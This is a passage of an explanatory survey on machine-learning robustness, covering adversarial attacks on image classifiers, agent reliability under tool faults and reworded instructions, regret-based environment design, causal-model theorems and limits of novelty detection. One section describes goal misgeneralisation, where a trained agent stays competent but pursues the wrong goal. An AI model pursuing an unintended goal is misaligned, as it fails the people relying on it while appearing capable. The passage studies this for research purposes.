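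The 2023 version of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has a harder test with eight attacks, including ones that use patterns of wood grain or coloured polygons. The attacker adjusts each pattern to fool the classifier being tested. The table shows the percentage of images that each of five classifiers labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Tiny change to every pixel | Average over eight unforeseen attacks |
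|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained against tiny changes | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-base, trained against tiny changes | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

DINOv2, a large model with no adversarial training, did best on the unforeseen attacks, though it still got more than 70% of the images wrong. ConvNeXt-V2-large had no resistance to tiny changes, yet it did better on the unforeseen attacks than a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny changes. Resistance to tiny changes, the usual test attack, is therefore a poor guide to resistance to other attacks.

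The average also depends on which attacks the testers include. DINOv2 leads only because of the polygon attack, where it scored 46.2% and ViT-base scored 8.1%. Without that attack, ViT-base would lead with an average of 28.3%, compared with 25.1% for DINOv2.

### Larger models and broader data

The most detailed recent evidence on scale comes from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six groups of changes. These included shifts in colour, geometric patterns laid over the image, and artistic renditions of the object. The changes were not tailored to the model being tested, so they were easier to resist than Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks. The measure was the share of a model's correctly labelled images that it mislabelled after the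 change.

That share fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, but by only 3.2 points for the same increase in data. At that rate, reducing it from 30% to 15% through data alone would take more than 50,000 times as many images. Larger models tend to be trained on more data, and when Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, the benefit of a tenfold increase in data dropped to about half a percentage point.

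The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images did almost as well.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images covered with translucent geometric patterns. This made the model more robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns with new colours. A tester who had tried only new shapes might have concluded that the model could classify images under any pattern. Six volunteers came close to doing so, labelling more than 93% of images correctly at every level of difficulty, while the best models tested labelled about 87% correctly under the heaviest pattern.

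These results show that the gap has narrowed for the kinds of change tested. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar changes, because billions of web images probably include many drawings and snowy scenes, so a large model may have been trained on something similar. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares design choices on 23 kinds of artificial change, but it notes that earlier work found only a weak correlation between resistance to artificial distortions and resistance to natural ones in models trained from scratch.

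*Generalist++* (2025) combines several models trained on different tasks into one that resisted unseen distortions better than the standard methods it was compared with. But *Position* (2024) notes that researchers have little theory to predict which other attacks a given defence will withstand, so they mostly have to find out by testing.

### Faults, new formats and reworded requests

Similar tests now exist for AI agents, which in this context are language models that use tools such as web search or a company's database to carry out tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first released their study in February 2026, and the current version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. They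 then repeated the tasks with three kinds of change:

- Faults: tools failed or refused access, with a probability of 20%.
- Environment: the tools used different names, date formats or arrangements of the same data.
- Wording: each instruction appeared in five paraphrases with the same meaning.

The robustness score for each kind of change is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with the change}}{\text{original accuracy}},\; 1\right)$$

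An agent that solves 80% of the tasks before the change and 72% afterwards scores 0.9, while one that solves 40% both times scores 1. Like Freiesleben and Grote's definition, the score therefore measures the stability of performance rather than its quality.

Most of the models scored close to 1 for faults, such as a broken tool, and for changed environments. Rewording lowered scores more, by amounts that varied widely between models, although the newest ones were generally a little better. Rabanser and colleagues found the largest losses from rewording on the general tasks. They suggest that an airline request allows only a few valid sequences of actions, whereas an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may start with a different web search and drift further from the answer at each step.

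The high scores for changed environments depend on which changes the researchers chose. Rabanser and colleagues point out that they did not test reorganised databases or new versions of tools, both common in real use. The airline results also come from only 26 tasks. If an agent normally solves 20 of them and a change makes it fail one more, its score falls to 0.95.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that robustness needs separate tests, contrary to the view that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They say that view is true only of an agent that never fails, and current agents are far from that. An agent can also do very well on a fixed set of tasks and then do much worse after a small change to those tasks. The researchers recommend benchmarks that generate new variations automatically, and repeated testing as the world changes.

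### Environments chosen to expose weaknesses

A program can also search for situations that an agent handles badly. *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (Dennis, 2023) describes one such method, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020. The designer specifies a family of environments but leaves some details open, such as where the walls of a maze go, and the program fills them in. Two agents then attempt the resulting environment. The program's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's, which is an estimate of the first agent's regret.

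The program does best with mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet, so the mazes become harder as the first agent improves. It gains nothing from an impossible maze, which both agents fail, or from an easy one, which both solve. A program that only minimised the first agent's score would build impossible mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Maximin had the same problem with the earthquake that destroyed every water supply.

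Dennis compared agents trained to minimise regret with agents trained on random mazes and on mazes from a program that minimised their scores. He then tested them on new layouts, some designed by a person to be difficult. As the layouts became harder, only the regret-trained agents could still solve some of them. In another experiment, a simulated hopping robot trained to minimise regret coped better with changes in its mass and the forces on it than one trained against a program that minimised its score.

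Low regret can lead to success in every solvable environment. Suppose success always scores between 75 and 100, failure always scores between −1 and 0, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is at most 25 in solvable environments and at most 1 in the others. A policy that fails in even one solvable environment has a regret of at least 75 there. The policy with the smallest maximum regret must therefore succeed in every solvable environment in the family, including rare ones, though training may not find that policy.

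In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Dennis, applied this idea to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse is meant to find cheese, which is in the top corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses only 0.1% of the average reward, so ordinary training may never correct it. But its regret in the exceptional maze is as large as possible, so a program that searches for high-regret mazes will tend to produce more like it. In their experiments, regret-based training reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always remove it.

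These methods give more weight to rare environments, much as group distributionally robust training gives more weight to small groups. But a designer still has to supply the environment generator. If the generator can only move walls and cheese, it will never produce a locked door or a second mouse, even if the agent would have high regret in environments that contain them.

### What low regret reveals

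In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem that gives some reason to expect robustness to carry over. They considered an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and on variables that the decision does not affect. An intervention changes how one of these variables behaves, for example by fixing its value, and the agent knows which intervention has occurred. If the agent's regret stays low under a rich enough family of interventions, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model, which describes which variables influence which others and how strongly.

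The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a river will flood, and a correct bet pays 1. Rain causes a flood with probability 80%. The researchers tell the agent that they will make it rain with probability q, and will otherwise block the river upstream so that it can't flood. The probability of a flood is then 0.8q, so the agent should bet on a flood only if q is above 0.625. Researchers who see it switch at that point can work out that rain causes a flood with probability

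$$\frac{0.5}{0.625} = 0.8$$

They can find the probability of a flood without rain in a similar way, by mixing a forced dry day with a forced flood. If the two probabilities differ, rain influences floods. If rain and floods tended to occur together only because of a common cause, making it rain would not change the chance of a flood.

An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. If its regret never exceeds 0.02, the researchers' estimate of the 80% will still be between about 78% and 82%. In general, the error in the reconstructed model shrinks as the regret falls. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient to find low-regret decisions under such interventions.

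This helps explain how success on tested changes could extend to others, because the model reconstructed from the agent's bets also predicts the effects of untried interventions involving the same variables. However, the theorem requires success on a very rich family of interventions, far more than ordinary tests cover. It also doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to reason, since an enormous table listing the right bet for every intervention in the family would meet its conditions too.

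In 2025 Richens, Everitt, David Abel and Alexis Bellot extended the idea to agents that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose an action works 70% of the time, and an agent will try it 100 times but can choose whether its goal is to succeed at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice changes when k is around 70, and the probability can be estimated from where the change happens. Longer goals give a more precise estimate. An agent that can only pursue immediate goals need not contain a model of these probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its situation fully and can get from any situation to any other, which rules out traps.

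Both theorems fix the variables or situations in advance. If the river model has no variable for a chemical spill, none of the interventions will involve a spill. An agent could have zero regret under every change to rainfall and still not know what to do after a spill.

### Can a system tell that a case is new?

If an agent can't perform well in an unfamiliar situation, it might at least recognise the situation as unfamiliar and decline to act. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) studied how to train agents to do this. Such an agent can avoid an option whose payoffs it doesn't know, as many people avoid betting on the urn with an unknown mix of colours in Ellsberg's experiment, or it can fall back on a default action.

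Grau-Moya and colleagues train such an agent by giving it access to a group of models. The models tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in new ones, and the agent learns from experience what to do when they disagree. In their experiments, agents trained this way became sensitive to missing information. Disagreement is a useful signal only if the models respond differently from one another to something new.

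In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no method can detect new cases reliably in general. In their setup, a learner is trained on labelled examples of known classes and is then given a mixture of cases from known and new classes. It should label the known cases correctly and mark the others as new. It counts as reliable if, as its training data grow, its error rate approaches the lowest that any rule available to it could achieve.

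The best rule for telling new cases from known ones depends on where the new cases fall. Suppose a single number describes each case, the known cases are spread evenly between 0 and 6, and half of all future cases are new. If the new cases all lie between 8 and 10, the best rule marks everything up to 6 as known and makes no errors. If they are spread evenly between 4 and 6, the best rule marks everything in that range as new, which misjudges a third of the known cases and gives an overall error rate of about 17%.

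The training data are the same in both worlds, so the learner has to treat both worlds alike. If it accepts cases between 4 and 6, its error rate in the second world is 50%. If it rejects them, its error rate in the first world is 17% instead of zero. Even if it rejects only some of them, its error rate in one of the worlds will be at least 11 percentage points above the best possible. More training data won't help, because the data contain no information about the new cases.

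Fang and colleagues show that for many sets of rules the problem remains even if known and new cases never overlap. They also find conditions under which detection is possible. For example, suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, the known and new ones never overlap, and the learner can use any rule. The learner can then eventually see every known input and reject everything else.

Two years earlier, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Omar Montasser had proved a guarantee that seems to conflict with this. Their classifier may decline to answer, and it sees the test cases, without labels, before it has to classify them. With enough data, it will answer few test cases wrongly and decline few cases of the kind it trained on. This holds even if an adversary chooses the test cases. Both rates shrink roughly in proportion to

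$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where n is the number of examples and d measures the complexity of the rules under consideration.

Suppose a disease is present whenever a blood reading exceeds an unknown threshold. In the training data, healthy patients have readings up to 3 and ill patients have readings of 5 or more, so any threshold between 3 and 5 fits. The algorithm picks one such threshold, then looks for another that also fits the training data but gives different diagnoses for many of the new, unlabelled patients. It declines to diagnose those patients and repeats the search until it finds no more large disagreements. With more complicated rules, there may be far too many possible disagreements to avoid them all, so the algorithm uses the unlabelled patients to identify the ones that matter.

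The two results are consistent because they concern different tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that one rule, from a set of rules the learner already knows, determines the correct answer for both training and test cases. Fang and colleagues' learner has to recognise classes it has never seen, without access to any test cases. In the two-worlds example, the learner could have identified its world by looking at the unlabelled test cases, because only one world has cases above 6.

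The standards also differ, because Fang and colleagues count every mistaken rejection as an error, while Goldwasser and colleagues limit rejections only for cases like those in training. If none of the test cases resemble the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues' classifier can reject all of them and still satisfy the guarantee.

Their method also does not detect novelty as such. A patient with a reading of 50 may be unlike anyone in the training data, but every threshold between 3 and 5 classifies that patient as ill, so the algorithm gives a diagnosis. The diagnosis is correct if the threshold assumption holds, but it could be wrong if a broken machine produced the reading.

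Declining also requires a safe alternative. A doctor can examine the patients whom the algorithm declines to diagnose, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can turn to its mentor. A self-driving car that doesn't recognise its situation may have only seconds to respond, and its default might be to stop. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but could be fatal on a railway crossing, so whoever chose the default would have needed to anticipate the crossing.
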